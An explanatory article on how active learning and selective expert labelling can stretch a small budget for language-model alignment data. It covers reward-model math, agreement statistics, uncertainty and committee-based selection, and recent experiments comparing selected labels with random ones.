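# Active learning and targeted expert labelling for language model alignment data

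## What a scarce expert label can be spent on

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the model's current state determines which examples a person labels next. It is useful when unlabelled examples are plentiful but human labels are expensive. Developers of language models face this problem when they align a model, which means training it further so that it behaves as its developers and users intend. Alignment can require hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Another model can now produce most of those labels for about a cent each, though some will be wrong, while a doctor or lawyer may charge more than $100 an hour. Targeted expert labelling means choosing the few examples that these experts should review.

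### How labels shape a language model

After pretraining, a language model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Each label is an answer that someone had to write or approve.

The next option is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Picking the better of two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one, so raters can compare more pairs than they could write answers in the same time. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.

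The usual link between scores and choices, as Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, set it out, is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

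Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log P over all the pairs.

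The formula also shows that a wrong label does the most damage on pairs the reward model already ranks correctly. Suppose A is the better answer and the reward model gives it a lead of 2. A correct label adds a penalty of only 0.13 and pushes the lead up slightly. A wrong label, marking B as better, adds a penalty of 2.13 and pushes the lead down about seven times as strongly.

Once the reward model is trained, developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

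### Who supplies the labels, and at what price

An expert label is a judgement by a person qualified for the task. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao questions a model as a patient would and as a doctor would, looks for replies that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe, and writes better ones. Experts in her position also grade answers against a rubric they wrote with others in their field.

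It makes sense to treat an expert's judgement as the best answer available, but not as infallible. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), asked experts to compare finished work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced it. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

A model label comes from a language model or a reward model instead of a person. The source is often an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare each pair of answers 32 times, with the order of the answers randomised, and kept the majority verdict. On pairs that tested helpfulness, about 92% of the votes matched the majority. This measures only consistency, since a judge can make the same mistake 32 times.

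An expert label is expensive mostly because of the time it takes. In the OpenAI study, an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess one model output, at a cost of $86. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that cost from median wages, which they note probably understate what such experienced people earn. At that rate, 500 labels would cost $43,000 and take more than 900 hours. However, the outputs were long and came from tasks that take a professional about seven hours, while most alignment data consists of much shorter answers.

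Hourly rates give a better idea of what a short judgement costs. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories (Chiao works through it), lists an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute judgement costs $7.50, excluding recruitment, training and checking. Some specialists cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* relays a Bloomberg report of advertisements offering civil rights attorneys up to that amount. Paying these rates does not fully solve the shortage. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report, Mercor's chief executive puts the laboratories' demand for experts at three to four times what his company can deliver. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the advertised rates also suggest that experts are scarce.

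Annotators without professional qualifications cost much less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a very large preference dataset, puts a pair from its trained annotators at $0.10 to $0.70 and 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work. Banerjee and colleagues use an estimate of $1.30 for a pair from crowdworkers, derived from a 2022 project. Their figure for a synthetic helpfulness pair is about $0.01, including the cost of generating the conversation.

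The saving from model labels depends a good deal on which model does the labelling, and it is largest where the alternative is an expert rather than a crowdworker. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling an example costs at most a quarter of a cent with a model running on the researchers' own hardware, but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercial model. Crowdworkers in the same study cost £0.41 per example, with three people labelling each one.

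### Agreement beyond chance

Before trusting cheap labels, a team will want to know how well they match the expensive ones. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, and it can mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Take an invented case in which an expert and an LLM judge each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable | Total |
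|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Expert: unacceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge missed half of the answers that the expert found unacceptable, although the two agreed on 90 answers out of 100. Two raters who each labelled 90% of answers "acceptable" without reading them would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

Cohen's kappa removes the luck. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

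κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both raters had given each mark to half the answers and still agreed on 90 of them, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

When Banerjee and colleagues checked their evaluation on helpfulness, two people agreed on 80% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.58. Two LLM judges agreed more often, on 84%, but their kappa was only 0.44. The human figures are rough because they come from 50 comparisons rated by two of the paper's own authors. On summaries, the same two people agreed only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21, so human labels shouldn't be assumed to be clean. Kappa also doesn't show which of two raters is right. Judging that requires choosing whose labels count as the reference, and here the reference is the expert.

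### Training, correcting and measuring

A team with a budget for expert labels has a pool of unlabelled or model-labelled examples and chooses some of them for the experts to label. Which ones it should choose depends on which of three quite different purposes the labels could serve.

An expert label can be used to train a model, in which case its value is how much it improves the model on prompts that nobody has labelled. It can also be used to correct a dataset by replacing a wrong model label. A label that confirms the model's answer leaves the dataset unchanged, so it has no value for this purpose.

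The remaining use is to measure how good the model labels are, or how good a trained model is. Confirmations are now as informative as corrections, because the team is after a rate. Teams usually keep a gold set for this, a small set of expert labels reserved for measuring or correcting model labels. If the aim is to test a trained model, those items have to stay out of its training data, or the model gets credit for examples it has already seen. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, the researchers held 1,200 human-labelled comments out of training for evaluation. (Their labellers were paid crowdworkers, at about eight cents a label, and not experts.)

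An invented example shows how these uses conflict. A model has labelled a pool of 10,000 items, and the team can afford 500 expert labels. The model marked 1,000 of its labels as doubtful, and 30% of those are wrong. It was confident about the other 9,000, and 2% of those are wrong. There are therefore 300 errors among the doubtful labels and 180 among the confident ones, for a total of 480, or 4.8% of the pool. The example assumes that the experts are always right and that the team does not know these error rates in advance.

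If the team draws its 500 items at random, it should expect about 450 confident items with 9 errors and 50 doubtful items with 15 errors. If it draws all 500 from the doubtful items, it should expect 150 errors.

| | 500 at random | 500 doubtful items |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 24 | 150 |
| Errors left in the pool | 456 | 330 |
| Error rate left in the pool | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| Error rate among the items the experts saw | 4.8% | 30% |

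Having experts label doubtful items is a much cheaper way to correct the dataset than having them label a random sample. At $86 a label, each corrected error costs about $290 with doubtful items and about $1,800 with a random sample.

For measuring the error rate, however, the random sample is better. Its estimate of the pool's original error rate is right on average, with a 95% margin of about 1.9 percentage points either way. The doubtful sample shows an error rate of 30%, more than six times the true figure for the pool. The team could report the 30% as the rate for doubtful items only, but it would still have learned nothing about the 9,000 confident items, which contain 180 errors that would remain even if the team could afford to check every doubtful item.

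It is harder to tell from the table which selection is better for training. If the team trains a reward model on the whole corrected pool, correcting 150 wrong labels rather than 24 seems like a clear advantage. If it trains on the 500 expert labels alone, the doubtful selection contains no example of the kind that makes up nine tenths of the pool. In both cases the result depends on how much each label changes the model's behaviour on new prompts, which an error count does not measure. A doubtful item might teach the model a distinction it lacks, but it might also be one on which two experts would disagree, so that a single label teaches the model one expert's taste.

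### Four views on where the labels should go

Supporters of active learning would rank the pool by a selection score and give experts the examples the model in training is least sure about. Others would draw a random sample, because they doubt that more elaborate selection beats it reliably enough to justify the extra work. Others propose routing, in which a model labels most of the items and people label the doubtful ones, so the finished dataset contains both kinds of label. Some researchers would use the expert labels as a gold set to measure the error in the model labels and correct the totals computed from them, for instance with prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method that combines many model labels with a few human ones.

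## The view that experts should label where the model is unsure

A model learns very little from a label it could already have predicted. If it correctly rates a thousand easy answers as safe, paying a doctor $7.50 per answer to confirm those ratings mostly wastes money. Supporters of active learning want the doctor to label the answers whose labels the model can't predict. They can prove that, in a very simple setting, this greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

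### Ten labels for a thousand answers

Suppose a team has 1,000 medical answers sorted from least to most risky. An expert would accept every answer below some point in the list and reject every answer above it, and the team wants to find that point. It first shows the expert the middle answer. If the expert rejects it, the boundary is in the lower half, and the team can mark everything above the middle as rejected without further labelling. It then repeats this on the remaining half, a procedure called binary search. Ten labels are always enough, because the boundary has 1,001 possible positions, each label rules out about half of them, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

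Random labels are much less efficient, because most of them land where the verdict is already clear. Once the team has narrowed the boundary down to 1% of the list, a randomly drawn answer has a 99% chance of falling outside that stretch. In a very long list the two methods compare like this:

| Share of the list still in doubt | Chosen labels | Random labels, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | about 20 |
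| 1% | 7 | about 200 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 2,000 |

Each tenfold gain in precision takes about three more labels with binary search, or ten times as many with random labelling. Dasgupta (2005) gives the general form in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. For a tolerated error rate ε, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/ε with random labelling and to log(1/ε) with binary search. Binary search still needs about as many unlabelled answers as random labelling does, but those cost almost nothing.

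In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky analysed the same problem as a guessing game and measured the information from each label in bits. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit, and a question in the middle of the remaining stretch always provides it. The information from a random question shrinks towards zero as the stretch gets shorter.

### What the proof assumes

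The proof holds only if the expert never makes a mistake. If the expert wrongly rejects the middle answer, the team throws away the half of the list that contains the boundary and asks its other nine questions about the wrong half. An expert who errs on 10% of questions has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.9¹⁰). The real odds are probably worse, since binary search moves toward the boundary, where experts are most likely to slip or disagree. The team can protect itself by asking several experts about each answer, but the extra labels cancel part of the saving.

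The proof also requires that the model be able to represent the true rule, which here is a single cut-off on a single scale. Even when it can, a slightly richer set of possible rules may remove the advantage. Dasgupta considers a rule under which the only positive items lie in one short stretch of the line. In the medical example, the expert would accept everything except one unusual type of answer that makes up 1% of the list. That stretch could be in any of 100 places, and finding an acceptable answer in one place doesn't help the team work out which of the others contains the bad answers. The team has to check about 50 places to have an even chance of finding the stretch, however it chooses them. After it finds one bad answer, binary search quickly locates both ends of the stretch.

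Active learning is therefore much better at refining a roughly known boundary than at discovering new kinds of failure. This matters for alignment, where some of the most worrying answers are rare and unlike anything in the training data. A team that uses active learning needs another way to find its first examples of such failures, such as asking experts to write them.

### Measuring doubt with one model

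Real items don't come sorted on a line, so a team has to rank them by a selection score. The three most common scores use the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible labels. Below, p₁ is the probability of the most likely label and p₂ is the probability of the second most likely.

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁, and the team picks the items with the highest values.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂, and the team picks the lowest.
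- Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the labels and measured in bits, and the team picks the highest.

With only two possible labels, all three produce the same ranking, and the item at the top is the one closest to 50–50. With three or more they can differ:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe / borderline / harmful | 0.50 / 0.48 / 0.02 | 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.25 |
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.55 |
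| Margin | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Entropy | 1.12 bits | 1.54 bits |

Margin favours answer A, where the model gives safe and borderline similar probabilities. Least confidence and entropy favour answer B, which has a one in four chance of being harmful. A team that cares mostly about harmful answers would probably prefer to have an expert label B.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named this approach "uncertainty sampling". They wanted to avoid random samples because these can miss a rare category, and a classifier can't learn a category without examples of it. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category and a team labels 500 texts chosen at random, there is about a 61% chance that none of them belongs to that category.

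They tested the idea on the titles of Associated Press news stories, using ten categories that each covered between 0.07% and 0.5% of the stories. Each run started with three known members of a category. They trained a classifier on those three and used it to score 319,463 titles, then looked up the true labels of four titles with probabilities near 0.5 and retrained the classifier. They did this 249 times, bringing the total to 999 labelled titles. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of category members that the classifier finds with the share of its selections that are correct.

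In six of the ten categories, the classifier trained on 999 chosen titles had a higher average F1 than one trained on all 319,463. For stories about Burma, the scores were 0.65 and 0.46 respectively. Classifiers trained on about 1,000 random titles mostly did very badly, and in some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same score. Picking the titles most likely to belong to the category, which was the usual method in text retrieval, gave a lower average F1 than uncertainty sampling in all ten categories.

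The 500-fold figure probably overstates the method's advantage. More correct data should not make a classifier worse, and Lewis and Gale concluded that theirs made poor use of large training sets, most likely because it kept too many words as features. *Promptimizer* (2025), a paper on personal content filters, cites a 1995 corrigendum in which Lewis published additional data. Results also varied between runs. A run that began with three unrepresentative titles took a long time to find more members of the category. Even so, the method had a large advantage over random sampling on rare categories.

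### Two kinds of doubt

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the model hasn't learned enough to judge an answer. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more labels would remove it. The same probability can also mean that the case is ambiguous or that qualified people disagree about it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains no matter how many labels the team buys. Least confidence, margin and entropy can't distinguish the two because they use only the final probabilities.

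Ignoring the difference could waste a good part of a budget. The invented pool of 10,000 items has 1,000 doubtful ones. If we no longer assume that experts are always right, and they would split evenly on 400 of those, a team that picks 500 doubtful items without telling the two kinds apart would use about 200 labels on questions with no settled answer.

Query by committee, which Seung and colleagues proposed, is a way to tell them apart. A team trains several models on the same labelled data and sends the expert the items on which the models disagree. In the original version, each committee member is a rule drawn at random from all the rules that fit the labels so far, and the best question splits the committee in half. With a large enough committee, each answer eliminates about half of the remaining rules, as in the sorted list.

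A later score measures this disagreement in bits. Houlsby and colleagues, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), called the approach Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. For a committee, the information gain from labelling an item is

gain = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities)

The first term is the committee's total doubt about the label. The second is the doubt that would remain if the team knew which member to trust. Suppose that two members, equally credible so far, each estimate the chance that an answer is harmful:

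| Members' estimates | Average | Total doubt | Doubt within members | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Uncertainty sampling would treat these two items as equally worth labelling, since the average is 0.5 for both. But when both members give 0.5, neither label would favour one member over the other. When they give 0.1 and 0.9, a "harmful" label makes the second member nine times as credible as the first, and a "harmless" label does the reverse. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used the score to choose galaxy images for labelling, describes what the score rewards as "confident disagreement between possible models".

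Training several large models is expensive, so teams often approximate a committee. One common way is to run a single neural network several times, randomly switching off different parts of it each time, and treat each run as a committee member.

Theory supports using committees, but only under restrictive conditions. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that even with a committee of two, error falls exponentially with the number of labels, as long as the average information gain stays above some fixed minimum. Lewis and Gale objected that the analysis assumes noise-free data, a perfect classifier and the ability to draw rules at random from all those that fit, each of which they considered a problem in real tasks. In Seung and colleagues' simulations of a simple neural network, a committee of two did hardly better than random selection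 while labels were few relative to the size of the network, but showed an advantage later.

A label can also provide information about the model without improving its answers. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that the BALD score ignores which inputs the model will face in use. Committee members might disagree strongly about a bizarre prompt that no user would send, so the prompt would score well even though labelling it would improve nothing that matters. Disagreement among experts raises a different problem. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that active learning often assumes one true label per item, and so overlooks what could be learned from plausible differences between annotators. A committee score can steer experts away from ambiguous items, but a team that wants its model to recognise ambiguity may need several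 expert labels on those items.

### Why a batch needs variety

Binary search works because the team sees each label before it chooses the next question. A team that hires doctors can't easily work like this, because retraining a large model takes hours or days and the doctors need work in the meantime. The team therefore sends them a batch of items at a time.

*BatchBALD* (2019) describes taking the highest-scoring items as the usual way to fill a batch with BALD, which its inventors intended for choosing one item at a time. This amounts to adding up the individual information gains. The sum is too high when the items resemble one another, so a batch of 100 could easily contain 50 versions of one confusing question. For example, if the two members assign 0.1 and 0.9 to each of two nearly identical answers, adding the gains gives 1.06 bits, but it takes only 1 bit to find out which of two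 members is right. The true gain from the pair is about 0.74 bits, because the second label repeats much of what the first one revealed. If the answers were exact copies with the same label, the second label would add nothing.

Lewis and Gale were concerned about duplicates even in batches of four. They took two titles from just above 0.5 and two from just below, so that usually no more than half could be exact duplicates. Later methods do more to diversify batches, for instance by grouping similar items and limiting how many they take from each group, but this means some of the chosen items have lower scores.

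### Google's experiment with advertisements

The most striking recent result in favour of this view comes from *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a Google Ads blog post by Krause and Chang (2025). They trained language models to recognise advertisements that break Google's policies, using a method that combines model uncertainty, diversity and expert review.

The researchers begin with a language model with no special training for the task. They give it a description of, say, clickbait, and it labels a very large set of ads as clickbait or benign. Fewer than 1% of the ads in real traffic are clickbait, and many of the model's labels are wrong. The researchers then group similar ads into clusters, separately for each label. Where a "clickbait" cluster overlaps a "benign" one, the model has given different labels to similar ads, which suggests that it is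 unsure how to label them. From each overlap, the researchers send experts the pairs of ads that are closest together but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs to review, they prioritise those that cover more of the range of ads.

This procedure uses conflict between neighbouring labels as the sign of uncertainty, rather than the model's own confidence. The clusters provide the diversity.

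Krause and Chang randomly split the expert labels into a set for training the model and a set for evaluating it, retrain the model, and repeat the process with the improved model. They stop when the model agrees with the experts as closely as the experts agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

The experiment covered an easier and a harder task, and two small Gemini models with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers for each task. The selected sets contained about 400 to 450 expert-labelled training examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, plus about 250 and 150 for evaluation. All the models stopped improving after five or six rounds. The results are Cohen's kappas between model and experts:

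| Task | Model | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 selected expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25B | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25B | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with a tiny fraction of the labels, while the smaller one barely changed. Matching the results of 100,000 labels with a few hundred would still save a lot of labelling, but a kappa of 0.13 is so close to chance that the smaller model may have been unable to learn the harder task from either dataset.

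The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. The reduction in the experiment was about 220-fold to 400-fold. The label count used for that figure excludes the evaluation labels, and pairs of experts rated the examples, so the experts made considerably more judgements than were counted.

### What produced the gain

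The two conditions differed in more than how the researchers chose the examples, so the comparison does not establish that choosing the right examples is worth hundreds of times as many labels.

The baseline models learned from labels by crowdworkers rather than experts. Krause and Chang measured agreement between the two groups on the selected ads and found a kappa of 0.59 for the easier task and 0.41 for the harder one, so the baseline models' training labels often contradicted the expert labels used to judge them. The gap may be smaller on ordinary ads, since the selected ones were unusually confusing. The crowdworkers' kappas were slightly higher than those of the best models trained on expert labels, which were 0.56 and 0.38.

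The datasets also had very different class balances. About 5% of the crowd-labelled ads were positive (they broke the policy), compared with about 40% of the ads in the selected sets. A random sample of 450 ads from the crowd's pool would contain about 22 positive examples, while the selected set of that size contained about 180. Supporters of active learning can fairly count this as a benefit of selection, the same one that Lewis and Gale found with rare news categories. But the team could have got this benefit more simply by drawing ads at random, without clustering, separately from those that the first model labelled clickbait and those that it labelled benign. It could also have balanced the crowd data, which contained about 5,000 positive examples, enough for a set of 12,500 ads that is 40% positive.

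The researchers would have needed experts to label a random sample of the same size, and preferably a balanced random sample as well, to separate these causes, but the experiment included neither. The result is good evidence that a few hundred careful expert labels on well-chosen ads can beat 100,000 mediocre ones. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the ads, and studies that compare selected labels with random ones often find a much smaller difference.

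The evaluation probably favoured the selected condition too. Krause and Chang chose the evaluation ads by the same procedure as the training ads, so the models trained on expert labels were tested on ads like those they had trained on, whereas the baseline models had trained mostly on ordinary ads. With only 150 evaluation ads, a kappa of 0.38 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15, as large as the improvement on the harder task.

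In Krause and Chang's experience, expert labels need a pairwise kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. Their own experts reached only 0.78 on the harder task and the larger model still improved, so 0.8 looks more like a rule of thumb than a sharp limit. The concern about label quality is still well founded, because a few hundred labels leave little room for mistakes to average out, and the method picks the ads on which mistakes are most likely. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, note that most active learning methods struggle when labels are few, and struggle more when the annotators are unreliable.

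Much alignment data would fail this condition. The two people who checked Banerjee and colleagues' comparisons fell well short of it, especially on summaries. Trained experts with a detailed rubric might do better, but judging which answer is more helpful depends more on taste than judging whether an ad is clickbait does.

Krause and Chang promised a further post on how to reach such high agreement consistently, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. Google's closest post is *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), which studies how to divide a rating budget between more items and more raters per item so that benchmark results are reproducible. The comparison with randomly chosen expert labels is still missing.

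## Choosing which pairs of answers people should compare

A team collecting preference data can form many more pairs of answers than it can afford to have labelled. Thirty answers to one prompt make 435 possible pairs, and the team will usually pay for a label on only one. It could pick that pair at random or, as supporters of active learning would, use a selection score. Unlike Google's experiment with advertisements, the main studies of this choice compare their results with random selection.

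### How much one comparison can teach

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its features, such as the number of correct facts it contains, and multiplies each feature by a weight. The team doesn't know how much raters care about correct facts, so it wants to estimate that weight from their choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one comparison is

information = p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

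where p is the chance that the rater prefers the first answer. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information. The more of it a team collects, the smaller the error in its estimate of the weight.

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the rater's choice is. It equals 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. So if the difference in the feature stays the same, 100 comparisons with 50–50 odds give as much information as about 278 with 90–10 odds.

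This seems to favour the closest contests, but two nearly identical answers are also a 50–50 contest, and comparing them teaches nothing because their features don't differ. Widening the difference raises the second term and lowers the first. With a true weight of 1, the two balance like this:

| Difference in the feature | p | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
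| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The most informative comparison here is one where the rater prefers the better answer 92% of the time. With several features, a pair can be both evenly matched and informative, for instance when one answer is much more accurate and the other much clearer.

### Spreading comparisons across features

When there are many features, the information from each comparison is a matrix, and the team adds these matrices together. D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximize the determinant of the sum. This shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights plausibly lie.

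Take ten evenly matched pairs, each of which differs by 1 in either accuracy or clarity but not both. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the information about one feature, and the determinant is the product of the two totals:

| Comparisons on accuracy | Comparisons on clarity | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.5 × 0 = 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 |

D-optimal design would split the comparisons evenly between accuracy and clarity. Ten comparisons on accuracy alone would score zero on its criterion, because the team would still know nothing about how much raters value clarity. The related G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any single pair.

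Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these criteria are a poor fit for preference learning. Both consider how wide the range of plausible reward differences is for a pair, but not where that range lies. Suppose the team has these estimates for two pairs:

| | Estimated difference | Plausible range | Width-based priority | Zhao and Jun's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
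| Pair 1 | 3.0 ± 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | High | −1.0 |
| Pair 2 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | −0.5 to 0.9 | Low | 0.5 |

Pair 1 has the wider range, but all of it is above zero, so the team already knows which answer is better, and only pair 2 is still undecided. Zhao and Jun's score is the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference, and their method selects the pair with the highest score for labelling.

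Zhao and Jun show that their rule can need far fewer labels than a width-based rule. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and labelling one gives no information about the others. The reward difference is 1 in 99 of the pairs and 0.1 in the last. A width-based rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it keeps labelling the 99 easy pairs until it has settled the hard one. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs about 10,000 labels, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 200.

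They also tested their rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, using the existing labels. The rule produced a more accurate reward model than random selection, D-optimal design and three other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, started slowly and nearly caught up. On artificial data, however, it did much worse than every other method because it used its labels on a group of near-ties that all tested the same thing.

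Zhao and Jun aim to rank every pair correctly, so misranking two almost equally good answers counts as much as ranking a dangerous answer above a safe one. A developer would care much more about the second mistake. Zhao and Jun also do not establish how a better reward model affects the language model that developers train with it.

### Putting an error bar on a reward

No simple formula gives the uncertainty of a reward in a large neural network. A common solution is a form of query by committee that needs less computation than a committee of full models. One language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and several small networks, called heads, each turn that list into a reward. Melikidze and colleagues used 20 heads on top of a frozen language model.

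The heads start from different random weights and learn from the same comparisons. They learn to give similar rewards to answers like those in the training data, but their rewards can still differ on unfamiliar ones. A penalty keeps each head near its starting point early in training, which stops them all from settling on the same solution. A second penalty keeps their rewards centred near zero. Without it, the heads' scores could drift apart, because predictions depend only on the difference in reward between two answers, and this drift could be mistaken for uncertainty.

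The estimate is the mean of the heads' rewards, and the spread is their standard deviation. Melikidze and colleagues set the confidence bounds at the mean plus or minus 1 or 2 times the spread. To get the most optimistic probability that A beats B, they apply the logistic function to A's upper bound minus B's lower bound. For the most pessimistic probability, they apply it to A's lower bound minus B's upper bound.

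The method can fail to detect errors that all the heads share. The heads all use the same list of numbers from the frozen model, so if those numbers don't distinguish a safe dose from a dangerous one, no head can either, and the spread may be small.

Here are four invented answers to one prompt, with the constant set to 1:

| Answer | Mean reward | Spread | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
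| B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
| D | −1.5 | 0.3 | −1.8 to −1.2 |

Melikidze and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a pair, including these four:

- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic probabilities. Here it picks C and D, because C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 55% to 94%.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random reward for each answer from between its bounds and takes the answer with the highest draw. It then draws again until it gets a different winner. Here it always picks A and B.
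- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest answer from one set of draws and the lowest from another. It usually picks A and D, and sometimes B and D.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic probability of a win, with no random draws. It picks A and D, where A's chance could be as high as 98%.

InfoMax and DTS come from research on "dueling bandits", in which an algorithm learns about a set of options by comparing two at a time. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to find pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality.

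### Thirty models and an automated judge

Their pipeline, ActiveUltraFeedback, processes prompts in batches of 64 and repeats five steps:

1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt.
2. The heads estimate a reward and bounds for every answer.
3. A selection rule picks two answers to each prompt.
4. A judge decides which of the two is better.
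5. The researchers retrain the heads on the comparisons collected so far.

The experiment compared ways of choosing pairs for a language model to label, and collected no new human preferences. The model, Qwen 3 235B, scored answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. On a public benchmark, it agreed with people about 63% of the time.

The researchers built a dataset of about 60,000 pairs with each rule, using the same prompts. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on a benchmark called RewardBench 2. The starting model scored 0.506 and 0.290 respectively, and the gains over those scores were:

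| Rule | Mean fine-tuning gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For fine-tuning, choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random. The two rules meant to pick pairs whose answers differ in quality produced more than twice the gain of random selection. About half of their gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model grades the answers, but their gain on the other three benchmarks was still about twice that of random selection.

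The reward-model results are less convincing. InfoMax's lead over random selection is 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. When they repeated the selection and training five times, the average reward-model gains were +0.277 for DRTS and +0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as random selection's gain in its single run. The fine-tuning gains were much more reproducible, at +0.114 and +0.101 respectively.

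### Why clear contrasts trained better

The judge's average scores for the chosen pairs explain much of this:

| Rule | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 1.0 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.5 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.3 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.8 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.6 |

InfoMax mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose erratic quality is hard to predict. Even the preferred answers were mediocre, so DPO trained the language model to imitate mediocre work. DTS found two excellent answers, as intended, but the rejected one was nearly as good as the preferred one, so the model could learn little from the contrast.

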